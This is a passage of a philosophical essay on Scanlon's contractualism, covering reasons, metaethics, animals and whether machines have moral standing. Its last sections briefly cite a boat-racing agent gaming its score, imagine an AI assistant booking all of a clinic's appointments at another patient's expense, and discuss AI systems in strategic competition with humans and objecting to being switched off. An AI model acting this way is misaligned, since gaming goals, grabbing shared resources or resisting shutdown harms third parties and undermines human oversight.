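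Even setting chess aside, real authority may not all come from reasons. John Broome thinks that rationality has requirements of its own. Suppose a woman intends to get rid of a romantic rival and believes that she can do it only by poisoning her. She is irrational if she keeps this intention and this belief but does not intend to poison the rival. Yet she has no reason that justifies poisoning anyone. Her intention cannot give her one, because people could then justify any crime by deciding to commit it. Cureton (2016), in *Unity of Reasons*, therefore counts rationality and reasons as at least two basic normative notions.

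Niko Kolodny answers that the demands of rationality are only apparent reasons, or what seem to the person to be reasons. The woman thinks she has reason to get rid of her rival, so it seems to her that she has reason to use the poison. Kolodny's view explains why we find her inconsistent without implying that she has any reason to commit the murder. Scanlon's view is similar, since he thinks rational people are generally moved by what they take to be reasons. Broome could reply that she violates a real requirement, not just an apparent one. But she should give up her plan, and if she is too stubborn to do that, it would be much better for her to be inconsistent than to use the poison. It is hard to see what authority the requirement has if she has no reason to care about violating it.

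*The Unity of Normativity* argues that trying to define every normative concept in terms of a single one, such as a reason, faces "grave difficulties". It argues instead that these concepts are unified by their role in guiding our reasoning. This account could cover consistency as well as goodness and wrongness, without making any of them basic. Scanlon could agree that they all guide our reasoning and still ask why they should. He would answer that they give us information about our reasons, but this again raises the question of whether consistency does.

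Contractualism does not depend on all of these disputes. To apply the test of reasonable rejection, we need to know what people have reason to want, but not whether we can explain good toasters, the rules of chess or the irrationality of a murderer in terms of reasons. It would be far more damaging if Regan were right that we have reason to care about other people's lives only because what happens in them can make the world better. Scanlon would then have to explain why we should consider only what each person could reject, rather than ask which principle would make the world best.

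## What makes claims about reasons true in each domain?

An X-ray can show the hole in Tony's tooth, but no instrument can show that his toothache is a reason for him to see a dentist. Many philosophers are therefore suspicious of Scanlon's claim that facts about reasons exist but are not natural facts. According to Russell, critics such as J. L. Mackie assume that nothing exists except physical objects and whatever else empirical science can investigate. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon replies that there is no single test for what exists or what is true.

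### Each domain has its own standards

Scanlon distinguishes several domains, including mathematics, natural science and practical reasoning. We find out whether there is a prime number between 13 and 18 by doing arithmetic, whether bosons exist by doing physics, and whether Tony has a reason to see a dentist by considering what counts in favour of going. Scanlon says the standards of each domain properly settle its questions, so long as the answers don't conflict with the claims of another domain.

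This condition rules out claims about witches. Saying that a witch made the cow ill is a claim about the causes of illness, and we have good scientific grounds to reject it. But saying that Tony's pain is a reason to see a dentist doesn't contradict any scientific finding about pain. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books adds that natural science doesn't include the claim that it contains all truths.

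Scanlon often compares reasons with numbers. In arithmetic, we start with concepts such as "successor", meaning the next number along, and with axioms that seem clearly correct, and work out what follows. We don't need to find the number 17 anywhere. Scanlon thinks a spatial metaphor has "gotten out of hand" when someone says that 17 must exist "outside of space and time" and wonders how we could make contact with it. We learn about numbers by thinking about them in the right way, and he thinks the same is true of reasons.

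*Whose Metaethical Minimalism?* notes that Scanlon draws the idea of domains partly from Rudolf Carnap. Unlike Carnap, Scanlon does not think that linguistic rules settle the questions within a domain. Two people can understand the word "reason" and still disagree about whether wanting something worthless gives you any reason to get it.

The comparison with mathematics has limits, because mathematicians agree more than people who argue about reasons do. We also cannot assume that every domain allows stable conclusions. The review mentions that William James and Henry Sidgwick tried to put communication with the dead on a scientific basis, but their attempts never led to stable conclusions. If our thinking about reasons kept failing in this way, we might have to conclude that we had only been voicing our own reactions.

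Russell finds the phrase "properly settled" ambiguous. Rules of evidence can settle who a jury should believe robbed a bank, but they do not make it true that that person robbed it. If the standards of practical reasoning only settle what we are justified in believing, we still don't know what makes claims about reasons true. Scanlon sometimes makes the stronger claim that truths about reasons are "determined by the standards of the normative domain itself". But people can start from justified beliefs, reason carefully and still reach a false conclusion. Scanlon could avoid this problem by saying that the standards that determine truth are the correct principles about reasons, whether or not anyone has discovered them.

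### Why reasons depend on natural facts

If Tony's tooth stopped aching, his reason to see a dentist might disappear. Another man who was exactly like Tony in every natural respect, and in the same circumstances, would have to have the same reasons. Philosophers call this dependence of reasons on natural facts supervenience. It is puzzling if facts about reasons are not themselves natural facts, because we might then expect reasons to differ even when the natural facts were the same.

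Scanlon explains why people's reasons vary only with natural facts by distinguishing between pure and mixed normative claims. "Tony has a reason to see a dentist" is a mixed claim, because it is true partly because of the natural facts about Tony's tooth. It also depends on a pure claim, such as that anyone whose tooth aches has a reason to see a dentist who can treat it. The pure claim doesn't imply that anyone has toothache, or even that there are any dentists, so it would be true whatever the natural facts were. Since pure claims never vary, two people's reasons can differ only if they or their circumstances differ in some natural way.

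Moral conclusions can depend on natural facts in the same way. If human beings were born fully grown and educated, a ten-year-old would not have the objection to factory work that children actually have. Employing ten-year-olds might then be permissible, though the pure claims about what people have reason to want would not have changed.

In *What do you mean “This isn’t the question”?*, Enoch and McPherson (2016) object that this explanation only moves the puzzle to the pure claim. Suppose the fundamental pure claim were that we ought to do whatever produces the most pleasure. This would explain why our particular duties vary with the facts about pleasure. But anyone puzzled that duty and pleasure always go together would find the pure claim just as puzzling. They also point out that the explanation does not depend on Scanlon's idea of domains, since a philosopher who thinks normative facts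 are part of the fundamental structure of reality could give the same explanation.

Scanlon has still made some progress by replacing countless connections between particular facts with a few general principles, but he has not explained why those principles could not have been different. According to Russell, Scanlon thinks they are necessary in a special normative sense. Russell suggests that some may instead be true because of what their concepts mean, like the claim that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time. In *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, Rosen (2020) argues that Scanlon should accept that some pure principles are metaphysically contingent. That would weaken Scanlon's explanation, which relies on the pure claims being the same in every possible situation.

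### Does accepting a standard make it correct?

Everyone in a town might accept that a master may beat his apprentices for working slowly. On Scanlon's view, whether slow work is a sufficient reason to beat them depends on whether the townspeople have reason to accept this standard. Their agreement does not show that they do, because all of them could be wrong.

In the 2025 draft, Scanlon considers why we should start moral philosophy from common moral beliefs instead of going directly to the question of which standards we have most reason to accept. He answers that we have been asking that question from the beginning. In his view, we start from our considered judgements because they seem true to us, not because other people share them, and we may have to give up even the ones that seemed clearest.

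Contractualism asks us to imagine that people accept a principle, but only to find out whether anyone living under it would have sufficient reason to reject it. Actual acceptance does matter for some conventions, such as those about privacy, but even then people's reasons determine whether others must respect the convention.

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard gives acceptance a different role. As an expressivist, he thinks normative statements express attitudes rather than describe facts. In his earlier work, he argues that to call an action rational is to express your acceptance of norms that permit it. In his later work, he gives a similar account in terms of plans. Gibbard is explaining what we do when we call something rational, and he does not think that accepting a norm makes it correct.

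The New York Review of Books illustrates Scanlon's objection with a borrowed car. You swerve to avoid a cat, hit a tree and crumple the fender. When you return the car, you tell the owner that saving the cat was a good reason to swerve. If you are only expressing your acceptance of a norm that ranks a cat's life above a fender, she may wonder why she should care which norms you accept. Scanlon thinks you are trying to point out a fact that doesn't depend on either of you. She may disagree, but you have at least offered her a justification.

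An expressivist can reply that you are expressing your attitudes to the owner, not reporting them, and inviting her to share them. She can respond by expressing her own. Expressivists can also talk about truth. Saying "it is true that you had a good reason" may just be another way of saying that you had one, and someone who accepts the relevant norms can sincerely say both.

The possibility of error gives Scanlon a better argument against expressivism. If you wonder whether you are wrong to value cats so highly, an expressivist can say that you are checking one of your norms against others you accept. But you can also wonder whether the norms you use for checking are mistaken. Russell thinks expressivists cannot make sense of our highest-order plans being mistaken, since there is nothing further to check them against. Scanlon can say that these plans would be mistaken if they did not fit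 the facts about reasons, but he then has to explain what makes our standards for thinking about reasons better than some other set.

### The invented domain

In 1998 Scanlon suggested that there are standards for thinking about reasons if some method lets us reach some conclusions about reasons, and we have no reason to find fault with the method or the conclusions. McPherson (2010), in *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, points out that if there were no reasons at all, we would have no reason to find fault with anything, so the standards would still exist. Scanlon could say instead that standards are correct when our reasons support them. But if he also explains claims about reasons by appealing to these standards, his explanation is circular.

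McPherson then gives a more general argument, starting with chess. Moving a knight diagonally is against the rules. This is true whatever a particular player thinks, and a beginner can be mistaken about it. Scanlon had noted that claims about reasons can also be true or false, that we can be wrong about them, and that they seem to be about something independent of us.

McPherson next imagines a game called schmess, which is like chess except that knights may move diagonally. Claims about legal moves in schmess have all these features too. Neither game has deep authority over us, so the features cannot explain why reasons have it.

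He then invents a standard for action. You have a "schmeason" to do something to the extent that it would increase total suffering. If poking Artemis with a stick would hurt her, you have a reason not to poke her and a schmeason to poke her. Claims about schmeasons, which philosophers also call counter-reasons, can be true or false, and kind people often fail to act on the schmeasons they have.

Suppose a whole community lives by counter-reasons, thinks carefully about them and criticises anyone who ignores them. Its standards are consistent and do not conflict with science. If the standards of a domain settle what is true in it, this community's claims seem as legitimate as ours. We can tell its members that they have strong reason to stop hurting people, but they can answer that we have strong counter-reason to start. Each side is right by its own standards, like a chess player and a schmess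 player who accuse each other of cheating.

Nearly all of us think that reasons have an authority that counter-reasons lack. McPherson concludes that something outside both domains must explain this difference, but Scanlon hoped to avoid appealing to anything outside them. Scanlon can't easily dismiss the demand for an explanation, because he makes a similar demand of others. He rejects the view that our reasons depend on our desires about our own desires, partly because he doesn't see how such desires could have the necessary authority.

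Enoch and McPherson add that Scanlon's account seems to imply that too many things exist. Suppose we consistently describe magical elves who live in a part of the universe that can have no effect on ours. Nothing in science conflicts with the description, so on this account the elves seem to exist. Scanlon responds that in such cases we should ask whether we have any reason to be concerned with these things, not whether they really exist. He also says the question about a domain is whether it gives us a helpful way of discussing certain matters. Enoch and McPherson reply that two and two would make four even if mathematics were no use to anyone. Wodak (2017) argues that if Scanlon's kind of view were true, we could create reasons from nothing.

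Scanlon returned to domains in *Normative realism and ontology* (2017), but he had already answered an earlier version of the argument about counter-reasons in his 2014 book. He says that conclusions about counter-reasons conflict with ours only if we interpret them as conclusions about reasons. Suppose "there is a counter-reason to poke Artemis" just means that poking her would increase suffering. Then we agree, and we can add that this is a reason to leave her alone. If it instead means that her suffering counts in favour of poking her, it is a false claim about reasons.

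Enoch and McPherson think this misses the point. They are asking why it is a mistake to live by counter-reasons at all, not whether we disagree with the other community. They compare its members to people who have the concept "grue" and lack the concept "green". On one common definition, a thing is grue if it is green and we first examine it before a certain date, or if it is blue and we don't. These people could say many true things about what is grue, but they would be dividing up the world in the wrong way. Enoch and McPherson want to be able to say that counter-reasons are similarly ill-suited to reality.

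Sepielli, in *Quietism and Counter-Normativity*, gives a reply close to Scanlon's. He asks what role the word "counter-reason" plays in people's lives. If they use it to guide their decisions exactly as we use "reason", and its meaning does not tie it to suffering or any other natural fact, then it applies to the same things as "reason". People who think that pain is a counter-reason for hurting someone are then misapplying their own word. If the word's meaning does tie it to suffering, they have a different concept, which Sepielli argues has less authority.

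This seems the right way to answer the objection, but to adopt it Scanlon must give up the reading of his view on which a domain's standards are whatever consistent standards people in fact use. On that reading, the other community cannot be misapplying its word. Sepielli warns that parts of Scanlon's argument, read in a certain way, support the critics. Scanlon has to say that a community can be wrong about its own standards, as the masters and apprentices were. The idea of a domain then does less to explain what makes claims about reasons true. Its main use is to identify which kind of argument we need to find out whether they are true.

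It is also unclear whether his critics can do better. Suppose that reality has a normative structure that reasons fit and counter-reasons do not. A member of the other community could accept this and still ask why she should care about fitting it. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, raises a general version of this question, arguing that knowing the facts about what we ought to do does not settle what to do. If he is right, adding more metaphysics will not help. Scanlon would say that concluding that you have conclusive reason to do something does settle what to do.

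### How could we know about reasons?

We know there is a tree outside because it affects our eyes. Scanlon thinks that facts about reasons don't affect us in this way, so some philosophers suspect he needs a mysterious extra sense to detect them. He relies instead on reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls named and many moral philosophers use.

Suppose you believe that only your own pleasure and pain give you reasons to act, but you also judge that you have a reason to help a suffering child when you easily can. You cannot keep both beliefs, and on reflection you may be much surer of the judgement about the child. You then look for a better principle, work out what else it implies, and revise either the principle or your judgements when they conflict.

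Beliefs can fit together without being justified. Scanlon imagines believing, without any evidence, that there is a rock on the moon with his name on it. This might fit with everything else he believes, but he would not be justified in believing it. The judgements we start from must also seem clearly true under good conditions for thinking about the subject, and still seem true after we have looked for implausible implications.

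A sceptic may ask why something seeming true gives us any reason to believe it. According to The New York Review of Books, this doubt would destroy science too, because observations also depend on how things seem. The sceptic's own argument depends on premises that seem true to him.

Enoch and McPherson raise a more difficult problem. Even if most of our beliefs about reasons are justified and true, we would still want to know why they match the facts. If a woman predicted the weather correctly every day without ever looking at the sky or a forecast, we would expect an explanation. If we became convinced that there wasn't one, we might stop trusting her predictions. Scanlon cannot explain the match by saying that facts about reasons cause our beliefs about them. Sharon Street has made a related challenge prominent by appealing to evolution. Natural selection would have favoured creatures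 that avoided injury, whether or not they had reason to avoid it.

Scanlon could answer that evolution made us want to avoid pain, and that we do have reason to avoid it, so it is no surprise that our beliefs are correct. But this assumes one of the beliefs in question. We also assume that our eyes are reliable when we study how they work, but we can explain why we would see something different if a tree in front of us were not there. Evolution, by contrast, would have made us think we had reason to avoid pain even if we had none. Calling reasons a separate domain does not remove this difficulty. It is hard to fully accept the sceptical conclusion, though, because anyone who says that we should give up our beliefs about reasons is making a claim about what we have reason to believe.

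### Questions without answers

We can be much surer that people have reason to avoid hunger and pain than that one person's need for privacy outweighs another's need for safety. We might assume that every such comparison has a correct answer, even if we can't find it. We assume the same about questions of arithmetic, even though Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can yield every arithmetical truth.

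In his 2025 draft, Scanlon says that, as far as we can tell, the facts about reasons are not fully determinate. If contractualism is correct, facts about what we owe to each other depend on whether people have sufficient reason to reject certain principles, so some moral questions may have no determinate answer.

The office worker has to decide how much of her salary to give to people in extreme poverty. She could not reasonably reject a principle that required her to give ten pounds a year, but we can assume that she could reasonably reject one that left her destitute. Between the two there may be an amount for which it is neither true nor false that her reasons for refusing are sufficient. If so, there may be no fact about whether it is wrong for her to keep that money, however well she understands her own situation and the needs of the poor.

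It would not follow that she may keep the money. On Scanlon's view, an act is permissible if there is at least one principle that permits it and that nobody could reasonably reject. If there is no fact about whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that let her keep the money, there may be no fact about whether keeping it is permissible. But an act is permissible if even one principle that permits it clearly passes this test, whether or not the others do, and it is wrong if every principle that permits it clearly fails. Many moral questions can therefore have definite answers even if many comparisons between reasons do not.

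This helps explain why people disagree so persistently about aid. It also makes Grey's case harder for Scanlon, since most people are confident that Grey may keep his organ, but the comparison behind that judgement is unclear enough that it might have no answer.

Indeterminacy also weakens García Gibson's reply to Nagel, which was based on the assumption that when rich and poor people object to rival principles about aid, one objection should be weaker. If some comparisons between objections have no answer, neither objection has to be weaker, and then we could not truthfully tell the office worker that she owes the money or tell a hungry person that the office worker doesn't owe it.

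## Does contractualism reach animals and artificial agents?

The office worker and the hungry person may never settle how much she should give him, but each can understand the principles they disagree about. A dog or a three-month-old baby can't understand any principle. In his 2025 draft, Scanlon says that the morality contractualism describes "applies only to rational beings", meaning those that can assess reasons and justifications, because only they can have reason to accept or reject moral standards. But a man who kicks his dog in a bad temper does something wrong, and slapping his baby would be worse.

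Suikkanen describes two ways this difficulty arises. First, the theory says we have reason to follow moral principles because doing so recognises each other's ability to assess reasons, and a dog lacks that ability. Second, the theory makes wrongness depend on who has reason to object, and many philosophers think you can have a reason to do something only if you can do it. A dog cannot object to a principle, so on that view it would have no reason to object even to one that let people boil dogs alive whenever they felt like it. The same would be true of a baby or an adult with a severe cognitive disability.

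Dog lovers could reject that principle on their own behalf, because knowing what was happening would distress them. Suikkanen finds this unconvincing, since most of us think the dog matters in its own right. If the man lived alone on an island and nobody ever heard about the dog, kicking it would be just as bad.

### Explaining cruelty by other reasons

In 2025 Scanlon leaves animals outside narrow morality and explains in some other way why we should not hurt them. He had already said in 1998, in a passage Everson quotes, that we have reason to prevent pain, and stronger reason not to cause it, whether or not the creature in pain is rational. On his view, a person who is indifferent to animal suffering has a serious moral failing, and hurting animals without good justification is wrong in the broad sense. When a human being is in pain, we may have the additional reason that we owe it to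 him to help.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the utilitarian's response that if suffering explains why it is wrong to torture a dog, we should say the same about torturing a person, and we no longer need to mention justification. But suffering doesn't explain everything about how we should treat people. If a man refuses a painful operation that would save his leg, we should normally respect his decision, because he could reasonably reject a principle that let surgeons overrule their patients whenever they knew better. If a dog with the same injury resists treatment, the vet may muzzle it and continue.

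Scanlon therefore doesn't count the narrow scope of his theory against it, because he thinks it reflects "a real difference" between our relations with rational beings, with whom we could live on terms we can all justify to each other, and our relations with animals. He quotes Bentham's remark that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, and adds that what happens to them can give us reasons that it is morally objectionable to ignore. He admits he has no account of this wider part of morality, though he doesn't think utilitarianism is the right one. He can say that the man should not kick the dog, but he has no theory of how much the dog's pain matters compared with people's interests.

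Babies are a harder case for Scanlon. Most babies grow up, and an adult could object to a principle that let people slap him as a baby, since his infancy is part of his life. But this argument doesn't cover a baby who will die within the year, or someone who will never be able to assess reasons. In 1998 Scanlon said that such people are born to us, or to others to whom we owe justification, and that this "tie of birth" gives us good reason to treat them as human. He said we should then ask which principles they could reasonably reject if they could understand the question.

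It is not obvious why birth should matter so much more than other ties. A family may be far closer to a dog they have had for twelve years than to a stranger's baby. If the appeal to birth fails, Scanlon cannot simply give up the conclusion it was meant to support, because, as Everson says, we might be persuaded that we cannot wrong animals, but surely not that we cannot wrong children.

Leaving animals out also causes trouble when we ask what people owe to one another. Everson points out that if we keep an abuser away from his victim, we harm the abuser's interests, but nobody thinks we wrong him. If the victim is an animal and only rational beings can object, it is hard to see what would defeat the abuser's objection to a principle that lets us intervene. Scanlon might say that enjoying another creature's pain is no reason at all. But a farmer who keeps hens in tiny cages usually has an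 ordinary reason, since bigger cages cost more. The hens cannot object to the small cages, so the farmer's objection to a rule requiring bigger ones may be the strongest that anybody has. If so, Scanlon would have to conclude that we owe it to no one to follow the rule, and then argue that we should follow it anyway.

### Carruthers on moral standing

Peter Carruthers goes further than Scanlon. In *The Animals Issue* (1992), he defends a contractualist account of morality, on which moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on to govern their dealings with each other, and he concludes that animals have no moral standing. He resists the suggestion that someone should represent animals when people choose the rules, because he thinks contractualism gives us no reason to allow it.

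Carruthers nevertheless thinks that all human beings have moral standing. No sharp boundary separates a baby from an adult, or a severely disabled person from one who is merely not very clever, so a rule that protected only rational people would invite abuse. A rule that excludes dogs does not carry the same risk, because nobody is likely to mistake a person for a dog.

Carruthers doesn't think we may treat animals however we like. He imagines Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth for good with her cat and uses it as a dartboard because she is bored. She violates no right of the cat's, and no other human will ever know what she did. But he thinks she acts wrongly because she shows a cruel character.

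The danger of abuse is a good reason to give every human being the same protection, and Scanlon could accept it, since he also considers how people would behave if they generally accepted a principle. But it is a strange explanation of why slapping this baby is wrong, because the slap would be just as wrong if nobody else were ever at risk. The explanation of Astrid's cruelty has a similar weakness. If the cat's pain is not itself a reason for her to stop, it is hard to see why ignoring it is a vice, when throwing darts at a dartboard is not cruel. Carruthers could say that people who ignore the pain of animals tend to ignore the pain of human beings, but Astrid will never meet another person. Scanlon avoids this problem because he thinks pain gives us a reason whoever feels it.

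### Trustees for those who cannot object

People who have hurt an animal sometimes feel guilty towards it, which suggests that they have wronged it. In 1998 Scanlon proposed a way to allow for this. When we ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, we could include objections from trustees, who speak for creatures that cannot assess reasons themselves. A dog's trustee could object to a principle that lets people in a bad temper kick dogs. The wish to vent anger is too slight to defeat that objection, so a man who kicks a dog for that reason wrongs it. A trustee could object in the same way on behalf of a baby.

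Everson reports that Scanlon thought a trustee could object to pain because of how it feels to the creature, not because it interferes with the creature's natural functioning. Scanlon was more confident about using trustees for human beings who cannot reason than for animals, a question he left open. In 2025 he said we need not "strain, implausibly" to bring animals into a relationship of mutual justification.

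Everson argues that trustees would undermine contractualism. Justifying my conduct to a dog's trustee does not justify it to the dog. Most dogs don't have a trustee, so I would have to imagine one, and I could just as well think of the objections myself. I would then be taking the dog's interests into account, which I could do without contractualism.

Everson also asks why paintings and canyons should not have trustees. Contractualists cannot just answer that it seems absurd to say we can wrong a painting, because they are trying to explain what it is to wrong someone. They can reply that a principle permitting people to slash paintings does not make any painting's life go worse, because paintings, unlike dogs, do not have lives. We can know that a dog has a life without first deciding whether we can wrong it.

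The complaint about imagining things is harder to answer, because Scanlon has to imagine things about ordinary adults too. A very humble person may be grateful for treatment that he could reasonably reject. In another of Everson's examples, Tom cannot grasp the difference between two principles about promises, only one of which passes the test. It would be intolerable if we owed Tom less because he is slow, so we have to ask what he could reject if he understood. But the ability to assess reasons comes in degrees, and once we imagine Tom as cleverer than he is, we need a reason not to do the same for a baby or a dog. Everson concludes that the line around rational beings is arbitrary. He thinks all that matters is whether a principle gives each reason its proper importance, and that the idea of justifying it to the person affected adds nothing.

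Scanlon could say that people need only enough reasoning ability to take part in justification. Rawls similarly compared having the capacity for morality to being inside a circle, where some points are nearer the centre than others but all are equally inside. This would explain why we owe Tom as much as anyone else, but it would exclude the baby as well as the dog.

Asking what a dog would object to if it could reason is also much stranger than asking this about Tom. A dog that could reason would hardly be a dog, and might want quite different things. This makes little difference in the case of a kick, because the dog already has every reason to want the pain to stop. A trustee would find it harder to decide whether the dog should object to being bred, or to being trained to guide a blind person.

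### Letting everyone object to an animal's pain

Parfit thinks Scanlon should drop the Impersonalist Restriction, a change that would make trustees unnecessary. The restriction allows people to reject a principle only for personal reasons, so a neighbour who sees the man kick his dog cannot reject the principle that permits it simply because the dog's pain is bad.

In 1998 Scanlon defended his formula by arguing that it describes what we owe to each other, and that impersonal reasons are by definition irrelevant to this. Parfit replies that Scanlon may define a contractualist sense of "wrong" however he likes, but if he also claims that acts wrong in this sense are blameworthy, he cannot settle by definition which reasons matter. An animal's suffering seems highly relevant to whether someone deserves blame for causing it.

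Without the restriction, anyone could reject a principle permitting cruelty to dogs by pointing to the dogs' suffering. The same argument would protect the baby, whether or not he will ever be able to reason. When the farmer objects to the cost of bigger cages, we could weigh the hens' suffering against his objection from the start.

Parfit's main argument is about future people rather than animals. Suppose we choose an energy policy that makes us slightly better off but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century from now. The policy will also affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living then would never have existed if we had chosen differently. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. We cannot appeal to the happier people who would have lived under the other policy, because they will never exist. Nobody seems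 to have a personal reason to reject the policy, but most of us think choosing it would be wrong. Parfit says we could reject the principle permitting it because such policies make things go much worse.

Contractualists might appeal instead to generic reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says play a key role in their accounts of obligations to future people. Whoever is alive in a hundred years will have reason to want clean air, so perhaps we can consider the objections of people in that position without knowing who they will be. But this would not help the dog the man kicked, because we already know which dog it is and the difficulty is that it cannot assess principles.

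Everson has another argument against excluding impersonal reasons. Beautiful old trees stand beside a road, and drivers sometimes die by crashing into them. People have a personal reason to keep the trees because they enjoy them, but the trees' beauty is also valuable apart from this enjoyment. Suppose that neither the enjoyment nor the beauty alone would justify the deaths, but that both together would. On Scanlon's account, we first consider only personal reasons and conclude that we owe it to the drivers to cut down the trees. We then ask whether the trees' beauty overrides this duty, and conclude that it does not. So we cut down trees that we should have kept. We could avoid this mistake by counting people's enjoyment again at the second stage, but then the first stage seems pointless.

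Scanlon could reply that the first stage establishes what the drivers can complain about. If we keep the trees, we may at least owe the drivers a lower speed limit. This is a reasonable thing to want from a theory of what we owe to each other, but it means we often cannot use the theory to decide what to do until we have considered many things it leaves out.

Parfit's proposal would fix this, but it does not explain how the man wrongs the dog. If the dog's pain is only something bad that anyone may object to, the neighbour has as much of a complaint as the dog. We would have to say the same about a baby who will never be able to reason, which is even harder to believe.

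### Korsgaard on fellow creatures

Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, thinks we owe it to animals themselves to treat them well. Kant thought we should be kind to animals only for the sake of our own characters and our treatment of other people. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that his own theory should have led him to a different view.

Korsgaard's argument starts from the way we treat our own good. When Tony goes to the dentist, he assumes that getting rid of his toothache is worth doing, and that other people should respect this. He thinks his pain matters because he is a creature for whom things can go well or badly, not because he can reason. A dog is such a creature too, so he cannot consistently deny that the dog's good matters. Only rational beings can make moral laws for one another, but she thinks those laws should also protect creatures who cannot make them.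 On this view, the man wrongs both the dog and the baby.

This fits what we think about pets. As Everson notes, a person who gets a dog seems to owe it to the dog to look after it, and we judge him more harshly for neglecting it than we would a passer-by. Scanlon, citing Korsgaard with approval, says that we have a different relation with rational beings. He also mentions her view that we should ask whether an animal has a good, which is a broader question than whether it can suffer.

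Scanlon could not simply adopt her argument, because he does not think Kant succeeded in deriving morality from rational agency. He could accept her conclusion as a claim about our reasons, but he would then have to admit that we can owe something to a creature that we cannot justify ourselves to, and explain what difference the ability to reason makes. The example of the man who refuses an operation suggests that being able to assess reasons gives him a say in how others may treat him, whereas the dog can only have a claim that we consider what is good for it.

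### What would a machine need?

Little has been published on whether Scanlon's theory covers machines. He wrote it about human beings, so we mostly have to infer what it implies about artificial agents.

We might owe a machine a justification for how we treat it. It might also owe us a justification for what it does, or it might only help people find principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We rarely need to distinguish these roles because an ordinary adult can fill all of them. But a dog has a life that can go badly and cannot assess principles, while a machine might be able to assess principles without having a life that can go badly.

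If so, such a machine could understand everyone else's objections without having any of its own. If we asked it whether people may switch it off whenever they like, it could describe the reasons of everyone who relies on it, but it could not object that being switched off would make its own life go worse. A trustee could not object on its behalf either, because the trustee would have nothing to protect. A machine that could suffer but not reason would be in the dog's position, and the same disagreements would arise about it.

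It is less clear whether a being must have feelings for its life to go badly. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems without feelings could in principle be persons in the sense of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. Rawls's persons have a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good (roughly, an idea of what is worth pursuing), and a machine might have both capacities without feeling anything.

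Even if this is right about Rawls, it does not settle what Scanlon should say. Suppose a machine is trying to cure a disease and we interrupt it. It may have a goal-based reason to object, like the scientist who wants to save lives, but under Scanlon's test we consider how a principle would affect the objector's own life. Success would also improve the scientist's life, but we would have to decide whether the machine has a life that success could improve. Scanlon also allows some objections that don't depend on well-being, such as the objection to being kept off the grass because of one's race. Perhaps a machine that could ask us for reasons could object to our refusing to give any, even if it felt nothing when we refused.

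To owe other people a justification, a machine would need to be able to assess reasons and act on them, but it would not need a life that can go badly. When a guard dog bites a visitor, we expect an explanation from its owner, and we should treat a machine that cannot assess reasons the same way. If a machine could assess reasons, its lack of feeling would not obviously excuse it, because Scanlon thinks our reasons don't depend on our desires. But he also says we should accept moral principles because they offer an appealing way of living with others, and it is unclear what this could mean for something with no life to share.

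Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that artificial moral agents without conscious experience would differ from human agents in their moral status and emotions, and that these differences affect relationships and responsibility. We may therefore have grounds for requiring a human to make certain decisions. A contractualist could agree, because a person who has been badly treated may want the wrongdoer to feel remorse, and a machine without feelings could only say it was sorry.

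Helping to find principles requires less of a machine. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) proposes modelling moral evaluation as an imaginary negotiation between the people an action affects. Each argument represents one person's point of view and rests on a principle that anyone in a similar situation could use. A program could carry out this procedure without having objections of its own or being responsible for how people use the results.

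### Bargaining with machines

Some recent proposals for AI rights sound contractualist because they involve contracts, but they rest on mutual benefit or the avoidance of danger. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that if companies build human-level AI systems that make long-term plans and pursue goals people do not want, humans and these systems would be in strategic competition, which could lead to catastrophic violence. To reduce the danger, they propose giving such systems basic private law rights. They argue that further regulation of these systems could work only after these rights were granted. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) compares the proposed rights with those of corporations, which can own property, make contracts and sue.

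*Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* also argues from risk, claiming that treating a capable system as a mere tool may become too dangerous, even if we are not convinced that it has any moral status. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) focuses less on conflict and treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can confer for practical purposes. For example, a society might make an AI system a party to contracts so that there is something to sanction if it breaks them.

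These may be good reasons to give machines legal rights, but they are not reasons to think that we owe machines a justification. The arguments from conflict are closer to the view of Gauthier, who accepted that animals and some severely disabled people fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. If we could reliably switch a dangerous machine off, we would have much less reason to bargain with it. But if we owed it a justification, we would still owe it one when we could switch it off, just as a baby's helplessness does not entitle us to slap him.

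## Whose values should a machine follow if its conduct must be justifiable to each person?

On Monday morning a clinic has ten free appointments left for the week. Ruth wants a doctor to look at her sore shoulder, but she won't know until the evening which day suits her best. She tells her AI assistant to get her the best time it can. The assistant could book all ten appointments and cancel nine once she decides. If it does, Daniel, who has a chest infection, will phone the clinic at noon and hear that it is full until next week.

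Even if the assistant cannot owe anyone a justification, Daniel seems to have a complaint against somebody. To identify his complaint, we need to know what an assistant like this should follow.

### From instructions to principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, considers six candidates. The simplest is the user's instructions, but machines can take these too literally. Gabriel mentions an artificial agent that researchers trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following the user's intentions would avoid such results. But Ruth may have intended her assistant to grab everything it could, and people sometimes intend much worse.

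The assistant could instead learn Ruth's preferences from her behaviour. But many sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and ordinary behaviour reveals little about what people want in emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, want to interfere in other people's lives, or expect very little because they have never had much. The assistant could instead act on what Ruth would want if she were rational and well informed. If she knew about Daniel, she might tell it to leave some appointments for others, but she might still put her own convenience first. Or it could do whatever is objectively good for her. This would stop it from helping her to harm herself, but as Gabriel says, stealing can be in a person's interest even if she isn't entitled to do it.

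An assistant that followed any of these five would consider Daniel only to the extent that Ruth cares about him or he affects her. Gabriel's sixth candidate is values, meaning that the machine does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society understands this. In practice, the machine would follow principles, which can combine the other candidates, for instance by letting users direct an assistant as they like unless this harms someone else. Principles can also protect animals or people not yet born, whom a user may ignore.

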